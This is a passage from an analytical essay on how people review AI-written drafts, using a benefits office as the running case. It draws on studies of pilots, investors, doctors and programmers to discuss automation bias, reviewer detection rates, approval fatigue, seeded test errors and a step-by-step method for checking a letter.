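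Every pilot then faced the same three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London, and the software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was a good choice. In the second, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software recommended Casablanca, but four pilots who had helped prepare the scenarios preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife.

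The third scenario contained a deliberately flawed recommendation. A power cut had closed Hamburg airport, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It didn't account for the other aircraft diverted from Hamburg, which had filled Hanover in the real incident behind the scenario. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed, so a pilot who thought about the wider situation could see the problem.

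In Zhang and Reicherts's summary of the results, pilots accepted continuous support more readily than recommendations, over-relied on it less and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both. Because they had been following the table before anything went wrong, they could fit a recommendation into what they already knew and didn't have to stop and review it.

The pilots' remarks as they worked show that some deliberately ignored the software's suggestions until they had chosen an airport, then took any match as confirmation. A few changed the software's criteria until it suggested the airport they already wanted, and counted that as confirmation too. One pilot tried this but couldn't get the software to suggest the preferred airport, and only then thought further about the choice.

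With about eight pilots for each version, the study is too small to show how large the benefits are, and its "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. Still, the pilots were professionals, and language models also make the kind of mistake built into the third scenario, where every stated fact is correct but the important one is missing. For the benefits office, the result suggests that a clerk who has followed a claim as the evidence came in could use a machine-written decision quite safely. But a clerk who first sees the claim in the finished letter is in the same position as the pilots who got only recommendations.

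### Two assistants for the same investor

A second experiment used a language model. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to invest for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a varied portfolio for about ten years. The participants chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of shares that trade like a single share, and 18 of them had experience with such funds. They chose first without AI, then once with each of two assistants in random order, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

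RecommendAI had a button that produced a list of funds to buy or sell, with short explanations. ExtendAI first required people to write down their plan and their reasons. It then returned their text with comments in bold that pointed out risks and gaps but generally didn't name funds to buy. People could use each assistant only once per round. The table shows averages or, for statements, the share of people who agreed.

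| Measure | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Number of trades | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Trades that reflected the AI's influence | 45% (the AI had suggested them) | 23% (they were not in the person's plan) |
| Gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Was helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
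| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

People's confidence matched their satisfaction when they used ExtendAI, but not when they used RecommendAI. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people either trusted RecommendAI's recommendations too much or felt that the decisions weren't really theirs and blamed the AI when the investments did badly. One person admitted following RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it". But another found RecommendAI more work, because they wanted to check every point in its explanations, whereas ExtendAI's comments on their own plan needed only a "small check".

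The paper also describes outcomes with ExtendAI as slightly better, which is a generous reading. People added an average of three countries to their portfolios with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, but individual results varied by far more than this difference. ExtendAI did better at balancing investments across countries, and RecommendAI did slightly better across industries. The team ran no significance tests, which is reasonable in an exploratory study of 21 people, so the safest conclusion is that neither assistant clearly produced better portfolios.

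People took about nine minutes longer with ExtendAI, and spent more than eight minutes writing their plans. They had needed 18 minutes in the first round without AI, though they were also learning to use the trading platform then. An office that copied ExtendAI should therefore expect better-considered decisions at best, and to save hardly any time. Some people found the writing annoying, while others said it stopped them from investing on a feeling.

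Timing also mattered. People who were still deciding got the most from ExtendAI, while those who had already settled on a plan tended to dismiss its comments or look for sentences that supported their plan. RecommendAI came early enough to offer new ideas, but so early that some people never formed their own view.

Neither experiment tested letters, and forward reasoning probably matters less for wording than for decisions. A benefits office could therefore have the clerk write the decision and the grounds for it in three or four lines. The software would comment on any gaps, and then the model would turn the result into a letter. The clerk would have done the thinking, as with ExtendAI, and would know what the letter should say, as the reporter does. This is the director's role, and it seems a better default than approval for a letter that contains a real decision.

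### The case for less human involvement

All of this assumes that a person improves the result, which isn't always true. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) below whichever did better alone, a small gap, and 0.64 above people alone, a fairly large one. The losses were greatest in decision-making tasks, as Fraser (2026) notes in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an essay on the language of medical AI.

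Both averages make sense if the AI is often the stronger partner. A person who would score 60 alone and an AI that would score 75 might score 70 together, because the person gains from the AI's answers but also overrules some that were right. Defenders of human approval can cite the 0.64 and opponents can cite the 0.23, so the argument depends on what the pair is compared with. The pair does better than an office with no AI, but it may do worse than an AI whose letters are sent unread.

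The same arithmetic applies to approvers. Suppose 90 of every 100 letters the machine writes are right. If the clerk corrects four of the ten faulty letters but spoils two good ones, 92 go out right. If the clerk spoils five, only 89 do, and the check has made the letters worse overall. As the machine improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more good letters to spoil. Offices that count only the errors their reviewers catch will never notice the letters they spoil.

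In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written case histories and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Most of the doctors who could use the model evidently gained little from it.

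Later trials found better results for people working with AI. In 2025, Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Doctors who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 clinicians working with a model that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the model gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, and 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90 per cent. The differences among the 82, 85 and 90 per cent scores could be due to chance. Clinicians who gave their opinion first did no better, which weakens the case for forward reasoning. The results also suggest that a well-designed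 exchange of views can bring a person close to the model's level, but they do not show that the person adds anything to the model's performance.

These models are old, and a current one would probably leave the doctors even less to add on such tests. But whoever wrote the case history had already done part of the doctor's job by asking the questions and recording the relevant answers. The doctor whose patient complained of nausea made a difference by asking whether she might be pregnant. A benefits clerk may know that the claimant rang yesterday to report a change of address. The trials give little reason to exclude people who have information that the model lacks, or who can go and get it. The case for an approver is weak when the model has the whole file and the clerk has only the same file and less time.

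Toma and Yusupov defend the doctor's role on different grounds. They argue that a model learns from a population and can't give the certainty that a decision about one patient requires. But a doctor can't give that certainty either, so the argument would rule out doctors too. Their more practical point is that models do worst on rare and atypical cases that were scarce in their training data. That supports having a person for unusual cases, if the office can recognise them in time.

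### The reverse centaur

A role that produces good letters may still be a bad job. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, made this objection in "Reverse Centaurs", a September 2025 column for the science-fiction magazine *Locus*. Doctorow (2025) explains in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* that a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a strong body, while a reverse centaur is a machine that uses a person as its assistant.

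Doctorow's example is a summer reading guide, distributed by the publisher Hearst in 2025, that recommended books that didn't exist. The freelance writer apologised for using a chatbot, but the journalist Jason Koebler noticed that he had written almost the whole 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had worked on similar lists in a team of three, with an experienced journalist supervising them and a fact-checking department to check their work. Doctorow concludes that the writer's real job was to be the "human in the loop" for an AI, with too much work to check it properly, and to take the blame when it failed. He calls such a person an "accountability sink", a phrase from the writer Dan Davies. Doctorow admits that nobody has established that Hearst or its supplier told the writer to use AI, but one person could hardly have done all that work without it.

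He contrasts this with his own use of a transcription model. He wanted to quote a podcast but had forgotten which one, so he had the model transcribe 30 hours of audio, then searched the text and listened to the passage to confirm the quotation. He chose the tool and the task, and he could easily check the result.

The objection also applies to skilled work. Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, quotes Doctorow's warning about radiologists who sign off an AI's reading of a scan. If the AI misses a tumour, the fault will be the radiologist's, because "It's their signature on the diagnosis." *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Progressive Geographies, 2026) reproduces the publisher's description of Doctorow's 2026 book, which gives the example of a programmer "reviewing impossible amounts of AI-produced code".

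The usual reply, which also relies on the example of programmers, is that directing and reviewing AI work can't be degrading in itself if well-paid people with plenty of other options accept it. Engineers at leading AI companies already spend much of their time directing AI agents and reviewing what they produce. Blodgett has met advocates in the software industry who want agents to write all the code while engineers grade it, though he finds the prospect "depressing and alienating".

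The reply is right about directing, but it doesn't solve the problem of an approver with an impossible workload. An engineer typically chooses the task, can run tests and can throw the result away, whereas the freelancer had a supplement to fill. Both review machine-written work, but they differ in how much they must review, what help they have and whether they can refuse. If an employer doubled the amount of code an engineer had to approve each day, the engineer would begin to resemble the freelancer, even with the same job title.

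Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, instead criticizes Doctorow for describing AI as auto-complete and expecting lost jobs to return when the bubble bursts. Miessler is more convincing on these points, given what models can now do. But Doctorow's complaint about work still holds even if his forecast about the technology is wrong, because a more capable model doesn't by itself give the reviewer more time, and an employer may respond to it by assigning more letters.

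Doctorow puts too much weight on who chose the tool. He says one can bet that people who find a tool useless had it imposed on them, and that those who like it chose it. Solove (2026) quotes this passage from the book in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. The investors in Reicherts and colleagues' experiment had both assistants imposed on them and still split almost evenly between them, because some wanted ready-made suggestions and others wanted to think for themselves. Offices that can let staff choose between directing and approving probably should, at least where either role would produce acceptable letters.

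### Matching the role to the task

The matches below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and an office with unusual staff or software might reasonably choose differently. In every row, someone with control over the system should be accountable for the result, whether or not they check the text.

| Task | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a disputed benefits claim | Author helped at single steps | The thinking is most of the work, and an approver could easily miss the fact that would decide an appeal. |
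| Replying to a patient with a new symptom | Author helped at single steps | The doctor may need to ask a question that no draft contains, and a draft saves little typing. |
| Summarising a long report before an important decision | Author helped at single steps | Only someone who has read the relevant passages can see what a summary leaves out, and software can help to find them. |
| Writing a letter about a claim the clerk has decided | Director | The clerk knows what the letter must say, so the model saves wording time and the check is quick. |
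| Shortening a reporter's own story | Director | The reporter has supplied all the evidence and will notice a missing point. |
| Writing code for a well-tested program | Director | The engineer defines the task, tests catch many faults, and the engineer can concentrate on what the tests don't cover. |
| Filling in a standard letter with amounts and dates from a record | Approver | The reviewer can compare each particular with the record, and the letter involves little judgement. |
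| Confirming or moving appointments | Handler of exceptions | Software can check the date against the diary, and a person can take the requests that don't fit. |
| Describing thousands of cheap products in an online shop | Auditor after release | Most errors do little harm and are easy to correct, so reading every description would cost more than it saved. |

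## How many errors reviewers catch, and what helps them catch more

An approver protects claimants only by noticing which letters are faulty. The detection rate is the share of faulty texts that reviewers notice and correct. Most of the evidence about it comes from doctors, who are a fair group to test because they know their subject and have strong reasons to care about mistakes.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

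Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the clerk's job and published it in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* both describe it. Twenty practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. They edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them, though no real patient was waiting. Four drafts were faulty:

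- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the child. The average doctor missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. One doctor corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one error.

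Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65 per cent missed each error, so at least 20 per cent must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have judged those doctors to be careful.

Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use. Only one doctor had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a faulty one. An office therefore learns very little by asking reviewers whether the system is safe.

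With only twenty doctors and four errors, the study was too small to give a precise detection rate, and people may take less care when no patient will read the reply. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a much higher share than a hospital would tolerate in daily use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors might catch an even smaller share of errors from a system that is nearly always right, but the experiment didn't test this by varying the number of faulty drafts.

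### Two trials with better results

Other trials seem to show doctors supervising AI well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected genetic heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with a written assessment from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model, which the cardiologist could also question. Heart specialists who didn't know which assessments were written with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13 per cent of those and 24 per cent of the ones written without it. Important content was missing from 18 per cent of the assessments written with AMIE and 37 per cent of those written without it.

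The cardiologists reported fabrications in about 8 per cent of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. According to the paper, cardiologists overseeing the model identify its fabrications "most often", but nobody checked for fabrications they had missed. If they noticed only a third, like the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, the true rate would be about 25 per cent. The 8 per cent also includes some diagnoses that the cardiologist merely disagreed with.

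The lower error rate is better evidence that the arrangement worked, but it could be due mostly to AMIE's good suggestions, such as a test the cardiologist hadn't thought of, and very little to the cardiologist's checking.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in doctors' notes. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot called PreA questioned patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 without it.

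The researchers then trained a program on a sample of the specialists' notes to identify which were written after a PreA report and which without one. It did little better than chance, which they call "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That claim is too strong, because the notes would have looked much the same overall if the specialists had accepted a few dozen wrong diagnoses among hundreds of right ones. When specialists recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's more than 90% of the time, which could mean that PreA was usually right or that the specialists followed it.

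Tao and colleagues also deliberately made copying difficult in the trial. Specialists saw the report on the patient's phone and had to write their own notes on another system. Software that puts a finished letter above an "Approve" button makes copying the easiest option.

Several differences might explain why the cardiologists and specialists apparently did better than the primary care doctors. Access to the evidence probably mattered more than expertise, because the primary care doctors were answering ordinary questions in their own field. The cardiologists could open the original scans, and the specialists had the patient in the room. But access isn't enough, since the message about the sick child also contained the signs of ketoacidosis and 15 doctors still missed them. The cardiologists and specialists also had to produce their own assessment, which gave them a reason to use the evidence,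 while the primary care doctors could finish the task by pressing "send".

Time doesn't easily explain the gap, since 15 seconds is hardly long enough to check a report, although the specialists then spent three minutes with the patient. The rarity of errors doesn't explain it either, because faults were more common in Biro and colleagues' drafts than the reported fabrications were in AMIE's. Part of the gap may not be real, because Biro and colleagues knew where every error was and could count the misses, while the other two teams had no list of errors to check against. Those two teams' results suggest that doctors can work productively with a fallible model, but don't establish how many of its errors they catch.

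### Shortcuts and approval fatigue

Programmers who supervise coding agents have more experience than most people of checking machine-written work all day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. All had used agents at work at least weekly. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They concentrated on reviewing the result, and relied on four shortcuts:

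- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". A clerk reviewing a benefits letter could take the same shortcuts, by reading the summary of reasons without opening the file or by trusting the letter's account of an unfamiliar rule.

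Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. This is reasonable for some tasks. A developer who only needs a demonstration may not care how the code works, while one developer whose colleagues relied on his code read and approved every line. But the second shortcut is less reliable than it seems, since METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed their tests. The fourth is worse, because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice that something is wrong.

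Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers, though the other five described similar experiences. The agents have improved a great deal since 2025, and developers may now give them larger tasks that are harder to check.

Some developers said that when they asked an agent to fix one problem, it might change other parts of the code, so they had to review everything again. A benefits clerk who sends a letter back to correct one date faces the same problem, unless the software shows exactly which words have changed.

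Approval fatigue makes such shortcuts more tempting. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two warning signs an office could look for in its records. Review times may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers may spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. Neither proves fatigue, because clerks also get faster with practice. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that slow reviews look conscientious can leave a letter open on the screen.

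Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking reviewers for approval less often. An organisation can specify which actions need approval and let the system do the rest, or have it present related actions as a group so that the reviewer sees how they fit together. They also suggest breaks, shorter shifts and removing targets that reward volume. These are sensible responses to fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them.

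### Training reviewers to expect errors

When reviewers catch few errors, an office often tries a training course first. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, in which all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half the doctors had accurate suggestions in all six cases, and the researchers planted errors in three cases for the other half. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the trial was meant to test whether trained doctors would still be vulnerable to the AI's errors when using it was voluntary.

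Doctors exposed to flawed AI advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with accurate advice. In one case, a woman's blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, citing the result of an electrical muscle test that the doctors had never been given.

These scores measure the quality of reasoning and can't be converted into a detection rate. A substantial problem remained after 20 hours of training, which is more than most offices are likely to give their clerks. Since every doctor took the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

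### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

Requiring reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's should counter anchoring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors who saw an AI's recommendation before forming a view became more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with a language model's explanation.

A November 2026 experiment found no such benefit from judging first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their classification.

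The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but made its accuracy fall with each block of ten sounds, from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone badly wrong.

The participants' average score fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so people were right only when they overruled it, and their detection rate was also 58 per cent. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent, and those who judged first scored 52 per cent, about the same as chance. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate as the AI failed, but they changed some of their correct answers to the AI's wrong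 ones.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell faster than trust in the system. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

People in the experiment also made the opposite mistake. In the first block, the AI was 90 per cent accurate but people working with it scored 81 per cent, so they must have overruled some of its correct answers.

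Someone unsure about a murmur can replay the recording but has no document that settles the matter, whereas a clerk whose decision conflicts with the letter can open the file and check whether the claimant's savings include a back payment. So judging first may help much more when the reviewer can resolve the disagreement. Still, the heart-sounds result and Everett and colleagues' trial, in which giving their opinion first did not improve clinicians' performance, are reasons not to rely on this safeguard alone.

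An office should make it hard for a clerk to overlook an AI-written letter that differs from the clerk's own decision. The clerk could record "grant" or "refuse" with a reason, and the software could hold any letter with a different decision until the clerk had checked the file. This would also let the office see how often clerks change their minds, and whether they were right to.

### Friction, sources and shorter drafts

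Friction means making approval take deliberate effort. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", requiring an explicit check before an action with serious consequences, and letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's answer. They note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so an office that judged its software by staff satisfaction might remove friction that was working.

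There is little evidence that any particular kind of friction helps reviewers catch errors in machine-written letters. The heart-sounds experiment tested one kind, an extra classification before every answer, and it didn't help. If the same question appeared on every letter, clerks would probably start answering it without thinking. It seems better to ask for something the clerk can find only in the file, such as the date of the latest medical report, and to ask only on letters where a mistake would be serious.

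Showing sources can help if reviewers open them. The cardiologists with AMIE had the original test data and could see that a finding wasn't in the scan report. The invented muscle test in Lahore would have been easy to expose if the software had linked each claim to a document, because no document existed for the test. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so a letter full of references to the file might get less scrutiny than one without any.

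An explanation of the AI's reasoning is a poor substitute for the evidence. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the lost accuracy. A clerk needs to see the bank statement itself, not just the model's account of it.

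Bańka and Chudziak's model of a reviewer with a fixed number of checks implies that shorter drafts should be easier to check, but none of the trials described here tested whether shortening a draft raises the detection rate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers live pilots in which nearly all AI drafts needed editing and the drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies, so there is often something to cut. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied similarly divided work into small pieces that they could test separately.

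An office can safely cut polite padding and repeated explanations from its letters, but should be careful about cutting facts. A letter that omits the reason for a refusal has fewer sentences to check but is less useful to the claimant. Omissions are also the hardest errors for clerks to see when they approve a letter, so a length limit could replace errors they might catch with omissions they probably won't notice.

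### A second model as first filter

Another model can check every draft without getting tired. The best direct evidence that this helps reviewers comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors, all trained in AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three models, each from a different developer.

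The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real but could be small. Because the doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, we can't tell from the trial which one helped. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

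Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Comparing answers is a good way to catch random slips, but it is likely to miss outdated advice that both agents learned from the same websites.

In VG's Norwegian system, the second model rejects about one in six attempts before a journalist sees them. A filter could have that rejection rate whether it catches most of the faulty headlines or only a few. Suppose it checks 600 headlines, 80 of them faulty, and rejects 100. Its detection rate is 75 per cent if the rejected headlines include 60 of the faulty ones, but 25 per cent if they include only 20, in which case the filter has also rejected 80 good headlines. To estimate the detection rate, someone has to read samples of both the passed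 and the rejected headlines.

Rejecting a good headline matters less when a machine wrote it than when a person did, because the first model can write another in seconds, so a filter can be fairly strict. But the filter will tend to remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, and a clerk who sees fewer errors may stop looking for them. If a filter catches 70 per cent of errors and a clerk used to catch 60 per cent, an office can't assume that the clerk will still catch 60 per cent of what remains, so it has to measure the two working together.

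### Does overseeing weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" combines the ideas that attention fades during a session and that skill fades over months or years. The evidence on attention is fairly good, starting with the laboratory vigilance studies that Bainbridge drew on, although none of the trials above followed clerks through a day of approving letters.

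The evidence on skill is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors and identifies one study that measured unaided performance after routine use of AI. The doctors in that study had used software that highlights adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards.

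A fall of a fifth would be serious if the software caused it, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed. Sánchez classes the result as a signal, which justifies further research but doesn't establish a cause, and concludes that nobody yet knows how large or lasting such effects are. The software also has clear benefits when it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients at other hospitals, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

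Colonoscopy is also a visual task, in which software points at something on a screen. Little research has tested whether people who approve letters gradually lose the ability to write or judge them. In the heart-sounds experiment, unaided accuracy held up while confidence fell, but a single session is far too short to reveal a loss of skill. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews also provide little independent support. The developers described feeling distant from code they hadn't written, and one found it hard to change even a font size, but nobody tested their abilities. Samir Passi also co-wrote both papers.

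The claim is plausible and has some support from one medical procedure, but it is unproven for writing. It also doesn't separate the effect of supervising a machine from the effect of no longer doing the work. If people lose the skill because they no longer do the work, the remedy is to keep doing some of it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They report no trial of either practice, but both take little time to try. If a letter takes 20 minutes to write without AI and 12 with it, having clerks write one letter in 20 without AI adds 24 seconds to the average time per letter. Newer clerks probably need more practice than this, since they have no earlier skill to preserve. The unassisted letters also give the office something to compare the AI's letters with, and show whether a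 clerk could still do the job if the software failed.

Rotating clerks between tasks may relieve boredom, but it won't preserve their skills if every task is approving drafts. It could even do harm by taking clerks off claims they have followed for months, because their knowledge of those claims helps them notice what a draft leaves out.

### Measuring a review step

An office needs two figures to find out how many faulty letters reach claimants. One is the error rate, the share of drafts that are faulty, and the other is the detection rate. The escape rate, the share of all letters that are faulty and still get past review, follows from them:

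escape rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If 10 per cent of drafts are faulty and clerks catch 60 per cent of those, 4 per cent of all letters go out faulty. The table shows what might happen if the software improved and clerks became less attentive.

| Situation | Error rate | Detection rate | Escape rate | Errors caught per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10% | 60% | 4% | 60 |
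| Slightly better software, less attentive clerks | 6% | 30% | 4.2% | 18 |
| Much better software, less attentive clerks | 2% | 30% | 1.4% | 6 |
| Much better software, no review | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0 |

A small improvement in the drafts can therefore leave claimants slightly worse off if it makes clerks careless. A large improvement helps claimants even if nobody reads the letters, because the escape rate can never exceed the error rate. In the third row, the detection rate halves but the number of faulty letters falls by almost two thirds, so an office that tracked only the detection rate might wrongly conclude that the new software had made things worse.

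Clerks also spend much more time on each error they catch when the software is better. If checking a letter takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 letters takes about 167 hours. That is under three hours for each error caught with the original software, and about 28 hours with the much better software. The extra time may still be worthwhile when an error could make someone lose their home.

To measure the detection rate, an office can plant seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in drafts on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break or retraining. A workable procedure has four steps:

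1. Collect errors that the software has really made, such as a wrong sum, an omitted fact or a plausible but wrong decision.
2. Put similar errors into a small share of ordinary drafts, without marking them.
3. Set the system to stop every seeded letter before it leaves the office, whatever the clerk does with it.
4. Count how many the clerks correct, separately for each kind of error.

The clerks should know that the office plants errors in some of the letters, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, which is welcome as long as the planting continues. Too many planted errors would distort the measured catch rate, because people look harder when they keep finding mistakes. At one planted error per 100 letters, a clerk who approves 200 letters in an afternoon will see two.

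Small tests give only rough estimates. If clerks catch 13 of 20 seeded errors, the measured detection rate is 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 43 to 82 per cent (Wilson method). If they catch 65 of 100, the interval narrows to about 55 to 74 per cent. Twenty seeded errors are enough to show that a review step is hardly working, but not to rank the staff, because a clerk who catches 16 may be no better than one who catches 13.

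Once the office knows the detection rate, it can estimate the error rate from its ordinary corrections. Suppose clerks properly correct 60 of every 1,000 real letters and catch 60 per cent of seeded errors. The 60 corrections are then about 60 per cent of the real errors, so there were about 100 errors and about 40 went out uncorrected. If the detection rate comes from only 20 seeded errors, of which clerks caught 13, the number that went out could be from about 13 to 80. The calculation also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones. The office should check this by having an experienced person compare a few dozen released letters with their files.

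Seeded errors don't show how often clerks spoil good letters. A benefits office could measure this with a method from *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, which recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The office could do this for a sample of claims and have a senior clerk establish the right decision from the file.

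An overall escape rate can hide how often reviewers miss the most serious errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, a misspelled medicine name and an error about a child who needed emergency treatment each counted as one error. An office should set a separate limit for each serious kind of error, and plant errors of that kind in drafts often enough to know whether its clerks catch them.

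## How to verify a machine-written text

Seeded errors can show an office that its clerks miss too many faults, but they don't show the clerks how to check a letter better. Reading a draft from top to bottom and stopping at anything odd is a poor method, because a fabricated reference looks just like a real one and a missing fact doesn't look like anything. For a text that rests on documents, a reviewer can do better with six steps, in this order:

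1. List what the text must contain before reading it.
2. Split the text into separate claims and rank them by the harm an error would do.
3. For each source, find out whether it exists, whether it contains the claim and whether it supports the conclusion.
4. Recompute the figures from the original records.
5. Go through the source material and look for anything the text should have included.
6. Write down each check and its result.

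None of the trials described above tested this whole sequence. The case for it is that each step catches errors the others tend to miss.

### One letter, step by step

Suppose the benefits office's software drafts the letter below, which has four faults. The letter is fictional, as are the rule and case it cites.

> You told us on 3 March that you had started a job. We went on paying you £90 a week for seven weeks, so we overpaid you by £720. Under rule 12, you must repay any overpayment. The tribunal confirmed this in *Harlow v Benefits Office* (2019). Please repay £20 a week. If you disagree, you can appeal within one month.

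Before opening the draft, the clerk lists what a letter about an overpayment must contain: the amount and dates, the cause, the rule that lets the office recover the money, any later contact with the claimant about the payments, and how to repay or appeal. Making the list first guards against anchoring on the draft. An office can keep standard lists for its common letters, so this needn't take more than a minute. The clerk then compares the draft with the list and sees that the draft mentions no contact after 3 March, but doesn't yet know whether there was any.

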